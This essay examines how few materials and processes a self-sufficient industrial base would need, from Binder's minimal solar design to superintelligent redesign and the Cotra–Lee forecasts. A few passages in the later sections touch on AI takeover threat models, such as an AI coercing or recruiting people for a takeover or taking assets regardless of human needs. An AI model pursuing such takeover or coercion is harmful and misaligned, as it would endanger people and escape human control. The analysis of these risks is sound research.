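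The iron-air batteries charge by turning iron ore into metallic iron and discharge by letting the iron rust. The ore, which is the main storage material, takes very little energy to obtain. The batteries return only about 55 per cent of the energy used to charge them, compared with 85 to 90 per cent for lithium-ion, but lithium-ion batteries need roughly ten times as much material for the same storage. The catalyst is the least certain part, because it has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests and would have to last a year. A simpler catalyst would lower the efficiency to about 50 per cent.

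Bare aluminium conductors on steel towers carry the power at 500,000 volts above and below ground potential. Doubling the voltage reduces the conductor needed to a quarter for the same loss, but higher voltages need taller towers. The total energy needed to build the line is lowest at around 500,000 volts.

The line is also a reason to have batteries, because without them it would carry all its power by day and need about 2.5 times as much conductor. At 1,000 km, the payback time is 10.4 days with batteries and 12.3 days without them. Adding a battery industry therefore reduces volume while increasing variety. If the panels stood beside the factories, the system without batteries would have the shorter payback time, 1.7 days, but the factories would have no power at night.

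### From ten days to sixteen

A payback time of 10.4 days would allow the system to double in 7.2 days if factories took no energy to build and worked instantly. In a slow-growing economy, the energy used to build a smelter is spread over decades of production. In an economy growing at a rate of λ per day, the average smelter is only 1/λ days old, so far more of that energy must be counted against each tonne of metal.

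Binder estimated how long each kind of plant must run before the energy passing through it equals the energy used to build it. An aluminium smelting cell takes 2.6 terajoules to build, and the metal it makes in a year takes 62 terajoules, so the two are equal after about 16 days. He multiplied each such time by the number of days the process adds to the system's payback time. The sum over all 36 processes is 154, and the growth rate has to satisfy

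10.4λ + 154λ² = 1

The solution is a growth rate of about 0.054 per day, or a doubling every 13 days. Delays raise the doubling time to 16 days. Copper and nickel refining take about a week each. A new smelting cell or porcelain kiln takes up to five weeks to build and start, because its lining cracks if it heats too quickly.

Binder used Claude to size the plants and estimate their building times, so the 16-day figure depends on designs that nobody has built. In a second calculation, which assumes the amount of capital that American industry uses today, the system would double in 32 days instead of 13, not counting delays. A doubling time of weeks therefore does not depend entirely on unusually light factories, although it still requires the new panels and batteries to work.

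### What is left on the list

The finished system contains these materials:

| Part | Materials |
|---|---|
| Panels | Three plastics, silica, aluminium oxide, zinc oxide, tin oxide, nickel oxide, two perovskites, carbon, copper, steel |
| Cables and converters | Copper, insulating plastic, aluminium, a magnetic iron alloy, silicon, steel |
| Lines | Aluminium, steel, porcelain |
| Batteries | Iron ore, potassium hydroxide, carbon black, nickel, two catalysts, two sulphides, polyethylene, steel |

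The system uses about 26 different materials, 13 of them in the panel. The panel has about a hundredth of the mass of a conventional silicon panel but a similar number of materials. The conventional panel has roughly a dozen, including glass, silicon, silver, aluminium, copper, solder and several plastics. The new panel uses no glass or silver, but its perovskites need lead, iodine and caesium.

Silicon illustrates the difference between volume and variety. A conventional solar cell contains about 350 grams of silicon per square metre, and the new panel contains none. However, the switches that control high currents in the converters still need about 4 grams per square metre of panel, so the economy has to keep the whole chain from quartz to purified silicon, wafers and a fabrication plant. Binder also rejected silicon carbide, which makes better switches, because its crystals grow too slowly.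 Using silicon instead makes the converter's iron core 2.7 times heavier.

The 36 processes also include aluminium smelting, copper and nickel refining, tower fabrication and the making of battery catalysts. Many depend on industries described earlier. The plastics start from ethylene and propylene, and refining aluminium ore requires caustic soda. Producers normally make potassium hydroxide by electrolysis, which yields chlorine as a coproduct. The aluminium cell contains cryolite, firebrick and concrete, none of which appears in the finished power system. The complete supply web would therefore include many more than 26 materials and 36 processes.

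Even the saving in volume is smaller over the system's whole life than the payback times suggest. A silicon panel that repays its energy in a year and lasts 25 uses 4 per cent of its lifetime output to replace itself. The new system repays its energy in 10.4 days and lasts a year, so it uses 2.8 per cent. This comparison understates the new system's advantage because its figure includes batteries and long lines, and the film alone uses only 0.3 per cent. But for the system as a whole, much of the faster payback comes from investing the energy for one year of service at a time rather than for 25 years in advance.

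Scale could change the list again. By Binder's figures, the system would exhaust known caesium reserves at about 61 terawatts, a little over three times the world's present power use. Doubling every 16 days, it would grow from the world's present power use to 61 terawatts in four weeks. Binder suggests using cells without caesium and, when iodine reserves run out soon afterwards, extracting iodine from seawater, which would add a process.

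### Robots, vehicles and chips

The design assumes plenty of robots to build and install the system, and vehicles to move the parts. Binder cautions that robots, vehicles and silicon chips need much longer supply chains and more advanced manufacturing than a power system does. He thinks they could limit growth more than energy, but finds them harder to analyse from first principles. Their absence is a large omission for a count of variety, because the system depends on robots, which depend on chips.

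In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader thought advanced chips might limit growth. Binder also replied that an economy already arranged to grow fast could compensate for slow chip production by having more chip factories. More factories would increase output, but each would still need the same lithography machines, gases and pure silicon. Another commenter suggested that production of older kinds of chip would be easier to expand than production of those made with extreme ultraviolet light. China's experience supports this, although older chips would give the robots less computing power for the same energy.

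Another reader calculated that extracting today's quantities of gold and silver from ordinary rock would cost more than the whole economy produces, and he noted that electronics needs gold. He acknowledged that users would cut back as prices rose. Ordinary rock also contains far less of both metals than the ores that miners use now. The solar power system's bill of materials includes neither metal, but its robots would probably need small amounts of gold for electrical contacts.

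## Does history explain the form of industry or its amount of complexity?

Binder's solar design takes far less energy to build than a conventional plant but needs about as many kinds of material. Most of the historical cases follow the same pattern. Each row below compares something history may have kept in place with an alternative people have used or proposed.

| Kept in place | The alternative would remove | It would add | Effect on volume | Effect on variety | Could people switch? |
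|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QWERTY keyboard | Nothing | Nothing | Slightly less typing time, if any | None | Yes, after about 100 hours of practice |
| Several railway gauges | Extra axles, bogies and hoists | Nothing | Less handling of freight | Slightly lower | The American South did in 1886 |
| Japan's two mains frequencies | A second set of generator designs, converter stations | Nothing | Less spare capacity | Slightly lower | Yes, for about ¥10 trillion |
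| Light-water reactors | Enrichment, giant forgings | Heavy-water plants, pressure tubes | Less mined uranium, more finished fuel | About the same | India chose heavy water |
| Old steelworks | The last uses of old techniques | Heat exchangers, electric controls | About a fifth less energy | About the same | Yes, as plants wear out |
| PVC from oil | Refining, cracking, oxychlorination | Carbide furnaces, acetylene plants | Nearly 50 per cent more energy | Eight processes instead of seven | China uses both routes |
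| Use of every coproduct | Units that upgrade coproducts | Burners | Nearly a quarter of the naphtha becomes fuel | About a fifth fewer kinds of unit | Yes, if the owner accepts the waste |
| Silicon solar panels | Glass, silver, most of the silicon | Perovskites, battery catalysts | Energy payback in ten days instead of a year | About the same | Nobody has manufactured the design |

Variety hardly changes in five of the eight rows, because the alternative either replaces some inputs with others or needs the same ones. Volume often changes much more, rising in some rows and falling in others.

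History adds the most variety where two solutions to the same problem both remain in use. Dropping a second railway gauge removes a few dozen kinds of parts, and dropping one of China's two routes to PVC would remove five or six of the 13 processes.

Variety can also fall when a builder accepts waste or a worse product, as China's chipmakers did when they worked without EUV scanners. Butadiene is the clearest exception to the pattern, since making it from coal takes far more processes than making it from oil. But most of the industry moved to oil, so lock-in did not preserve the longer coal route.

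These cases are not a representative sample. Economists usually study lock-in where two finished technologies competed closely for the same job. Such rivals probably need similar numbers of inputs. Complexity that built up gradually, without any contest, would not appear in the table.

### Essential and accidental complexity

Programmers have long distinguished necessary from unnecessary complexity. In *No Silver Bullet* (1986), the computer scientist Frederick Brooks called a difficulty essential if it is inherent in the software, and accidental if it comes only from the way people currently produce software. Early programmers had to keep track of registers and memory addresses. High-level languages removed most of that work and raised productivity at least fivefold, but programmers still had to work out what the program should do.

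Brooks used the distinction to set a limit on future gains. If accidental tasks take up a share *a* of all effort, removing them all multiplies productivity by 1/(1 − *a*). Productivity would only double if the share were one half, and a tenfold gain would require nine-tenths. The same arithmetic applies to a supply web, where a designer can cut the number of processes tenfold only if nine-tenths of them are unnecessary.

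Essential processes are harder to identify in industry than in software. Brooks thought a program's complexity lay mostly in what it had to do. A drainpipe only has to be a stiff, watertight tube of a certain width, yet making one from oil takes seven processes. If "essential" meant only what the product has to do, all seven would count as accidental. An essential industrial process therefore has to be one that appears in every workable way of making the product, and nobody knows all the ways. No known law sets a minimum number of processes in the way that thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for making iron, whatever the method.

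The answer also depends on how much the designer may change. Much of a programmer's work is fitting software to other people's systems and institutions. Brooks called the resulting complexity arbitrary but still counted it as essential, because redesigning the software alone cannot remove it. Japan's converter stations are likewise essential to an engineer who has to connect the two grids, but accidental to someone designing both.

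Software also differs from industry in that its volume and variety tend to grow together. According to Brooks, a larger program contains more different elements because programmers turn any two similar parts into one. In industry, volume and variety can grow separately. Cars and buildings contain many repeated parts, and a steel industry can double its output by copying its steelworks.

### Complexity that improves performance

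Brian Arthur, who built the model of lock-in, also asked why technologies become more complicated. His main example in *Why Do Things Become More Complex?* (1993) was the jet engine. Frank Whittle's original design of the 1930s had one moving part, a compressor joined to the turbine that drove it. According to Arthur's *Technologies and Improvement* (2008), the 1936 prototype had a few hundred parts, and its modern equivalent has more than 22,000 and 40 to 50 times the power.

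Arthur calls this growth structural deepening. Engineers add a subsystem to get past a limit, and the subsystem then needs additions of its own. Jet designers raised the air pressure with a series of compressors. These had to work at different speeds and altitudes, so the designers added adjustable vanes to regulate the airflow, and then sensors and controls to move the vanes. The compressed air could now surge backwards, so they added valves to release it, and the valves needed sensors and controls too.

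Most of these parts are there because people wanted more power, efficiency or safety, so history alone does not explain them. A designer who wants a modern engine will need many of the same subsystems. A designer who wants only the same power could build 40 or 50 copies of Whittle's engine, which would use a few hundred kinds of part but would be heavy and burn far more fuel. The figure of 22,000 overstates the growth in variety, because it counts individual parts and many of the blades in an engine are identical.

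Deepening sometimes ends when engineers find a simpler principle. Whittle's jet engine replaced piston aero-engines that had become very complicated. Arthur describes a cycle in which engineers push a technology to its limits, add systems until the returns diminish, and then replace it with one based on a new idea. He thinks complexity usually increases over time, but *Complexity and technological evolution* (Vaesen and Houkes, 2017) found too little credible evidence for or against that claim. A simpler machine may not have a simpler supply web. Jet engines have few moving parts but need alloys that stay strong at very high temperatures.

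Arthur also noticed that useless additions last where nothing removes them. Stanford University had 12 administrators in 1896. He wrote that by 1993 it had more than the British had used to run India in the 1830s. Part of the growth met real needs, such as managing research grants, but some offices survived because the careers they supported outweighed any outside pressure to cut them.

### Parts that become necessary without being useful

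Biologists have a more precise account of how a system can acquire parts that bring no benefit and then be unable to lose them. In *Irremediable complexity?*, Gray, Lukeš and colleagues (2010) proposed that complex machinery in cells may have grown this way, through a process that Arlin Stoltzfus named constructive neutral evolution in 1999.

*Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later* (Muñoz-Gómez, Bilolikar and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the process with a clock. Someone adds a gear that has its own power source and makes no difference to how the clock runs. Later the central gear loses its power, but the clock keeps going because the new gear drives it. Removing the new gear would now stop the clock, even though the clock tells the time no better than it did before the gear was added.

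In a cell, the extra component might be a protein that happens to stick to another molecule and hold it in shape. The other molecule can then tolerate mutations that would once have disabled it, and these mutations make it dependent on the protein. Reversal is unlikely because many different mutations can create dependence, and the molecule is fully independent only when all of them are absent. Suppose there are ten such mutations, each as likely to reverse as to occur. In the long run each is absent half the time, so all ten are absent only one time in 1,024 (2¹⁰).

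*How a Neutral Evolutionary Ratchet Can Build Cellular Complexity* (Lukeš, Archibald and colleagues, 2011) describes an extreme case in *Trypanosoma brucei*, the parasite that causes sleeping sickness. Its mitochondria, the parts of the cell that supply energy, produce garbled copies of some genes. More than 1,000 guide molecules and over 70 proteins repair the copies by inserting 2,965 chemical letters and deleting 318. The repaired copies produce ordinary proteins, which related species make without these repairs. Lukeš and colleagues argue that the repair system must have come first, because the errors would have been fatal without it.

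Other biologists doubt that such waste can build up indefinitely. A commentary in The Evolution and Medicine Review predicted that selection would eventually remove complexity that brought no benefit. Alderson and Doyle (2010) argue that complexity in advanced biological and technological systems arises mainly to make them robust. If so, some parts that look useless may matter only when something else fails. The neutral account is most convincing where selection is weak, as in small populations, because chance can then outweigh a slight disadvantage.

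### Has this happened in technology?

Brunet and Doolittle (2018), in *The generality of Constructive Neutral Evolution*, argue that constructive neutral evolution can occur in any evolving system where an existing component makes later faults harmless and the resulting dependence is hard to reverse. They add that the process always increases dependence but does not always increase the number of parts. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) suggests that neutral change may explain some complexity outside biology, but treats whether neutral change or selection explains a given case as an empirical question.

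The closest technological example is the computer disk drive. In *Robustness and complexity*, Frank (2023) looked for cases in which protecting a system had allowed its components to get worse, and this was the best one he found. Designers once relied on expensive drives that seldom failed. They later spread partly duplicated data across many cheap drives, under a controller that could restore the contents of any drive that broke. Individual failures then mattered less, so designers could use less reliable drives, which made the controller indispensable.

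The controller became hard to remove, as in the biological cases, but designers had adopted it because cheap drives and a controller cost less than reliable drives. Frank also notes that engineers can throw out a design and start again, whereas a species has to keep working while it changes. That is an important reason to expect less irreversible complexity in industry than in cells.

*The Evolutionary Ecology of Software* (Valverde, Vidiella and Duran-Nebreda, 2025) describes a model in which programs grow by copying. Each new file links to a few existing files chosen at random and copies some of their links. In real software, each new file appears to copy roughly the equivalent of one existing file's links. At that rate, the average number of links per file rises with the logarithm of the number of files. In a simple version of the model, it rises from about 5 in a program of 100 files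 to about 9 in one of 10,000.

The model reproduces several patterns in real software without referring to what any file does. Valverde and colleagues conclude that adaptation alone cannot explain the complexity of software. However, the model could match the pattern of links even if most of the links are useful. The match shows that the pattern could have arisen without design, but it does not show how many links a programmer could safely delete.

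Neither example measures how much of a physical supply web arose in this way. Competition is probably better at removing wasted volume than at removing unnecessary variety. A manufacturer will notice a process that adds 5 per cent to its costs, but may never question a special screw that adds a thousandth of a per cent. Industry could therefore contain many cheap and unnecessary items, which input-output tables would not show.

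### The smallest bacterial cell

Biologists have measured how much one organism can lose. Craig Venter's team started with *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a bacterium that already has unusually few genes. They first used existing knowledge to choose a minimal set of genes, but as *Investigation of Genome Biology by Synthetic Genome Engineering* recounts, the design did not produce a living cell. They then disabled genes in a working cell by inserting pieces of DNA, and sorted all 901 by the effect:

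| Effect of losing the gene | Number of genes |
|---|---|
| The cell cannot live | 240 |
| Severe harm to growth | 48 |
| Some harm to growth | 126 |
| Very little harm | 55 |
| No clear harm | 432 |

The resulting cell, JCVI-syn3.0, has 473 genes, 48 per cent fewer than its parent. *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* reports that it took two to three hours to double, compared with one hour for the parent. The cells also grew into long filaments and small sacs. *Data Incompleteness May form a Hard-to-Overcome Barrier to Decoding Life's Mechanism* reports that a later version restored 19 genes to correct these defects, bringing the total to 492.

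When the team announced the minimal cell, nobody could give a specific function for 149 of its 473 genes. Many of these genes had functions that were still unknown, and *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides* puts the share still unexplained at about 15 per cent. Danchin and Fang (2016), in *Unknown unknowns*, attribute part of the difficulty to the way evolution builds new functions from existing structures. They also found that asking what functions an engineer would need helped to identify many of the genes.

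A designer of industry should likewise expect to know what most parts do without knowing which can be removed. Engineers understand the purpose of a chemical plant far better than biologists understood those 149 genes, but some of the knowledge that keeps a plant running is tacit. Testing one part at a time can also mislead. If two genes do the same essential job, a cell survives the loss of either but not both. Similarly, China could give up either of its routes to PVC, but if it gave up both, it could no longer make the plastic.

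The 48 per cent figure does not apply directly to industry. The team mostly deleted genes rather than inventing replacements, whereas an industrial designer can replace several old processes with a new one. On the other hand, *Exploring lipid diversity and minimalism to define membrane requirements for synthetic cells* explains that the cell lives on complex nutrients it cannot make. In that respect it resembles the Pohang steelworks, which imported its machines. An industrial base with no outside suppliers would have to make the equivalent of those nutrients itself.

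### Technologies nobody developed

The comparison of industrial cases cannot include technologies that nobody developed. The engineers behind every alternative in the first table already had steelworks, machine tools and chemical suppliers, and designed things that could use them. Arthur (2007) found in *The structure of invention* that inventors usually borrow their principles from existing devices. Before arriving at the turbojet, Whittle considered rockets, a turbine-driven propeller, and a fan driven by a piston engine, all of which came from technologies with other uses.

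In Arthur's account, inventions also become building blocks for later inventions, so a society that started with different blocks might have reached machines and materials that nobody has imagined. Light-water and heavy-water reactors might look equally complex only because they are similar designs within a much larger range of possible technologies. Engineers have also had little reason to search that range for designs that need fewer processes. The historical cases are therefore weak evidence about how simple industry could become.

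Cases of lock-in are not evidence that a much simpler industry is possible. An undeveloped technology would also need supporting parts, and developing these is often most of the work. During the Second World War, American engineers planned to enrich uranium by passing uranium hexafluoride gas through porous barriers. The principle was simple, but the gas corroded the seals in the pumps and pipes, so the engineers had to develop new seals from Teflon. Some facts would also constrain any industry. For example, anyone who splits salt to get chlorine must also deal with the sodium.

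Another argument for history is that many small inefficiencies may compound. Suppose ten stages lie between an ore and a machine, and each uses 10 per cent more of the previous stage's output than necessary. The machine then takes about 2.6 times (1.1¹⁰) as much ore as necessary. Improving any one stage would save only about 9 per cent, so comparisons that change one technology at a time would miss most of the possible saving. There is therefore good reason to expect a complete redesign to save more volume than the individual cases suggest.

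Variety usually adds up across stages rather than compounding in this way. If each of the ten stages uses 11 processes where 10 would do, the total is 110 instead of 100, and the excess is still 10 per cent. The total would be 2.6 times as large only if every item at every stage needed 11 inputs instead of 10 and no two items shared a supplier.

Products in real supply webs share many of their suppliers. The car network that Persenda and Rius mapped has 152 product groups, which average just over two direct inputs each and lie about ten links apart. If no products shared inputs, ten rounds of branching would end in more than 2,000 separate inputs. An unnecessary part usually comes from mills and machine shops that also make necessary parts, and a designer can close a mill only after removing everything that depends on it.

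## What a superintelligence could leave out

A superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, could redesign products, the plants that make them and the machines in those plants together, making whole branches of the supply chain unnecessary at once. It could remove most of the constraints on today's industry that come from old decisions or human limits, but it would have to work around those that come from chemistry and physics.

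| Constraint | Could a superintelligence lift it? | Effect on volume | Effect on variety | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old plant | Yes, as it builds new plant | Lower | About the same | Strong |
| Incompatible standards | Yes, in a new base | Slightly lower | Slightly lower | Strong |
| Human consumption | Only if industry stopped serving people | Much lower | Lower, by a smaller share | Good for volume, indirect for variety |
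| Equipment built for human workers | Yes | Lower | Lower or higher, depending on the new machines | Good for offices, weak for machines |
| Limits on know-how per person | Largely | Slightly lower | Little change | Weak |
| Boundaries between firms | Yes | Slightly lower | Somewhat lower | Weak |
| Fixed proportions in reactions | No, but it could waste coproducts | Higher | Somewhat lower | Strong for the chemistry, weak for the saving |
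| Elements that functions require | No, but it could substitute some | Often higher | Somewhat lower | Good for single cases |
| Tools needed to make tools | No | Higher at first | Higher at first | Weak |

### Better plants and fewer grades

Perfect management would save less than the gap between average and best plants suggests. In a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50 per cent more output than the average plant from the same inputs. *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes that AI could remove only about a third of the spread, the part economists link to management, research, information technology and workers' education. The rest reflects pricing, location and errors in the data. Closing a third of the gap would yield roughly an eighth more output from the same list of inputs.

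Merging firms could reduce the number of materials the economy uses. The World Steel Association counts more than 3,500 grades of steel, many of which save a little weight or money in particular uses. A single designer for the whole economy could use far fewer grades by accepting heavier parts. But dropping a grade would close a mine only if no other product needed the same alloying metal.

General Electric developed a method for this kind of search, called value engineering, after the Second World War. *The Long March of Process*, in American Affairs, explains that an analyst asks what each component does, what it costs and whether something cheaper could do the same job. Removing a production step can also remove the operations that support it. Human analysts have to concentrate on expensive parts because their time costs money. A superintelligence could examine every part, down to the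 screws, including the cheap, unnecessary ones that competition leaves in place, although nobody has measured how many of those there are.

### Machines that need no operator

Factories without people need no offices, toilets or drivers' cabs, and their machines can take different forms. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect many early robots to be humanoid because most existing equipment suits human workers. Later designs could be more efficient because they would not have to suit human workers.

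Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology, argues in *Toward deep automation* that humanoid robots are a poor choice for mass production. To make a product that takes 1,000 motions, a factory could use 1,000 general-purpose robots that each make whole products, or a chain of 1,000 simple devices that each perform one motion. If each device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten times as fast, the chain produces 1,000 times as much per dollar.

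The chain saves much volume but could increase variety, because it may need 1,000 device designs instead of one robot design. Drexler expects AI to design the devices, and computer-controlled machine tools and 3D printers to make their parts. If so, most of the added variety would be in the parts' shapes, and the metals and machine tools used to make them could stay the same.

Drexler also expects designers to develop machines and products together, so that each part suits the tools available. A designer who wanted to keep the list of tools short could make this a strict rule, choosing the tools first and allowing only products they can make. The products would often be heavier or less efficient than today's.

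### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Timothy B. Lee, a technology journalist, doubts that AI systems would know enough to run industry alone. In a conversation with Ajeya Cotra, he imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind (Cotra and Lee). He thinks restarting the chip factories might take decades, because thousands of workers know details such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a fault.

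Cotra replies that companies have a financial reason to train AI systems on this work before any such event, and that more capable systems could learn it quickly from textbooks and experiments. The first point is convincing for profitable processes that already exist, but not for new ones, which nobody has run yet. Tacit knowledge is therefore a reason for an AI to copy today's plants, because a clean-sheet design would have to do without much of it.

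The second reply depends on how fast experiments can be run. An advanced chip spends about 90 days in the factory, and *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes that an automated economy could cut this to about 30. At that speed, an AI that had to see finished chips before its next attempt would get about 12 attempts a year. It might need few full attempts, because it could test many variations at once and check individual steps before a chip was finished. Steel takes about three days to make, which allows over a hundred successive attempts a year even without a speed-up. Lee's warning therefore applies much more to chips than to steel.

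### Elements, reactions and tools

A designer has more freedom in choosing elements than in changing reactions with fixed proportions, because one element can sometimes replace another, with some drawbacks. For the same resistance, an aluminium wire needs about 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper wire but weighs half as much. An economy could therefore wind its motors with aluminium instead of copper if it accepted bulkier motors and more troublesome joints. Closing the copper mines would also require substitutes for copper in its other uses, and would end the supply of by-products such as tellurium.

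Chipmaking offers a larger trade of lower volume for less variety. An electron-beam writer draws a circuit directly on the wafer and can make finer lines than an extreme ultraviolet scanner. Chipmakers already use these writers to make masks, the patterned plates whose image a scanner projects. A builder who used only writers could drop the scanners and masks while adding little to the list.

A simple writer is slow. For example, one with a beam of 10 nanoamps and a coating that needs 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre would take about 27 days to expose a third of a 300-millimetre wafer. An extreme ultraviolet scanner exposes roughly 200 wafers an hour, so replacing one would take about 130,000 simple writers. Writers with many beams are much faster but more complicated. No company could sell chips made so slowly at a competitive price, but an AI with cheap robots might accept the slow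 speed to make its first chips.

An industrial base with no outside suppliers must also make every tool it uses, including the tools that make those tools. Some precise tools can be made without an earlier precise tool. For example, a machinist can make flat plates by grinding three of them against one another in pairs. Two plates could fit together with one domed and the other hollow, but three can all fit one another only if they are flat. Such methods are slow, and flatness is a small part of what a chip factory needs. No factory has ever made all of its own equipment, so there is only weak evidence about how small a complete set of tools could be.

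### Cotra's and Lee's forecasts

Cotra and Lee disagree about when AI could keep industry going without people. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, called this plausible within five to ten years. In the conversation with Lee, she said it was more likely than not within ten. Lee gave it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty years and a 10 to 20 per cent chance of never happening, with a median estimate of fifty years.

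Cotra thinks robots are held back more by their control systems than by their bodies, so better AI would make existing designs useful. Lee doubts that their hands are good enough and expects repair to be an even bigger problem. A robot that works for a week before a motor fails is not much use on a remote site. He cites a company whose small delivery robots worked well around 2020 but were still uncommon six years later. This is weak evidence about a superintelligence, because the company had human engineers and probably thin profit margins, but it shows that a working prototype can take many years to spread.

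Lee also argues that the variety of products and inputs in a modern economy increases the number of people it needs, because robots may do 99 per cent of the work at each site while somebody still has to be there for the rest. If a mine in Chile supplies a necessary material, that person has to be in Chile. Suppose industry has 50,000 such sites and each needs one person present at all times. Covering the shifts takes about five people per site, or 250,000 in total. A simpler industrial base with 500 sites would need 2,500. Cotra says the number matters because an AI attempting a takeover might coerce or recruit a few thousand people, but would find it much harder to do this with millions.

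Clara Collier, who led the conversation, asked how anyone would automate the thousands of components upstream of chips and energy, where companies have less incentive to try. Cotra answered that general-purpose robots would do most of this work. People automated arithmetic and chess with specialised programs, but training on a broad range of text gave models the ability to code, converse and write essays at around the same time. She expects physical work to follow a similar pattern.

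Cotra's answer explains how AI could cope with a large supply web without making it smaller. A robot that can learn a thousand jobs still needs the materials and machines for each. If she is right, AI might become self-sufficient without simplifying industry much, and it would have less reason to try. A shorter list of inputs would be more valuable if Lee is right, because every site removed would also remove some of the awkward tasks robots cannot do.

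### Would nanotechnology remove the supply web?

Davidson and Hadshar divide the growth of an automated economy into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. They guess this could raise physical output about tenfold through better work, better organisation and more people in manual jobs. In the second, robots replace those workers and at first double in number about once a year. In the third, very small machines build other objects, and the doubling time might fall to days or weeks.

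The second stage still has long supply chains. Forethought expects sets of factories in which machines make parts for other machines, as in industry today, rather than individual robots that copy themselves. Some writers on AI risk conclude that only nanotechnology would remove the need for long supply chains, since tiny machines might build what they needed from local air, rock and sunlight.

Bacteria show that a system can copy itself using very few outside inputs. Cyanobacteria live on light, water, air and dissolved minerals, and the fastest double every couple of hours, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*. But each cell makes roughly 3,000 kinds of protein and runs hundreds of reactions, so much of the variety is inside the cell. Cyanobacteria also cannot generate electricity for other uses, form large rigid structures or send energy over long distances. They therefore show that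 life does not need long supply chains, but not that anyone can build a chip factory without them.

Nanotechnology may not be the only way to shorten the chains. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The Industrial Explosion* proposed living robots that would multiply as fast as fruit flies, then merge into larger bodies and build ordinary factories. Cotra thinks small, partly biological machines could make AI self-sufficient before ordinary robots do. Lee accepts that a sufficiently capable AI would probably find a route like these, but thinks it might take decades to develop. Nobody has built any of these systems, so there is little evidence of how long they would take. A network of electron-beam writers would be less exotic. It would still need pure silicon, vacuum pumps and many other supplies, but fewer than today's chip industry does.

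### The old base has to build the new one

A superintelligence with a perfect design would still have to start with today's factories. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how long the change would take if a planner could choose the best investments for 71 American industries. The planner keeps consumption at its present level and uses existing methods, with robots in place of workers. Energy output is the measure of progress, because everything needs energy and power stations are slow to multiply. Before counting construction delays, energy output grows as follows:

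| | Years to double | Years to reach four times | Years to reach eight times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, present operating hours | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| Cost of robots and computing, present hours | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Cost of robots and computing, plants run day and night | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

The first doubling of energy output is slow because the United States makes too little machinery and metal for rapid growth. Once the planner has corrected the mix of industries, output can double in about 1.0 to 1.3 years. The inherited mix therefore delays even a perfect planner by about 1.4 to 3 years. This is a form of path dependence, but it fades as new plants outnumber old ones. With realistic construction delays, the shortest first doubling takes about 4 years instead of 2.4.

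Demolishing old buildings and machines for their parts would save a few months at most. American fixed assets are worth about $50 trillion, but most are being used to provide things people need, and much of the rest is housing, which is of little use for building factories. An AI that did not care about people could take more of these assets, but it would still have little use for the housing.

Better designs could speed up the change, but with diminishing returns, because concrete has to set and furnace linings have to cure. Suppose each dollar of capital makes *a* dollars of new capital a year, and new capital takes L years to start work. The growth rate λ then satisfies

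λ = ae^(−λL)

With a delay of half a year, a tenfold improvement in design (raising *a* from 1 to 10) increases the growth rate less than fourfold, from about 0.70 to 2.65 a year.

The model measures volume, so it does not estimate how long a planner would need to build at least one of every necessary plant. An AI might not need to double American energy output before its own industry could survive alone. But a small industrial base needs nearly as many kinds of plant as a large one, and new kinds need testing before anyone can copy them. The old and new bases would both run during the change, so variety would rise at first and fall later.

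### The missing engineering estimates

Designing such a base in detail would provide better evidence. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) says that many people forecast how capable AI will become, but almost nobody works out how hard particular technologies would be to develop. It proposes defining a technology precisely, stating what the AI systems can do and how many there are, and then estimating the time or resources they would need to develop it.

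Epoch AI defends the approach with successes such as Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's calculation in 1903 that liquid fuels could take rockets into space, 41 years before a rocket got there. It admits that it chose favourable examples. It also answers the objection that nobody can predict a superintelligence's designs by arguing that if a billion AI systems as able as human experts could develop a technology, a billion smarter ones could too.

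The only public example Epoch AI could think of in July 2026 was Damon Binder's minimal solar power system. Binder published another estimate in August, but it covers the growth of a whole economy and assumes no new technology, so it is not what Epoch AI asked for. Cotra wants a map of how many people, machines and power stations the present AI population needs, and she guesses that it needs tens of millions of people.

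The researchers on these projects would not count the different materials and processes a self-sufficient base requires unless they added that to their estimate. A complete list drawn up by human engineers would be useful even if it were far from the shortest possible, because if the design worked, the length of the list would be an upper limit on the number a superintelligence would need.
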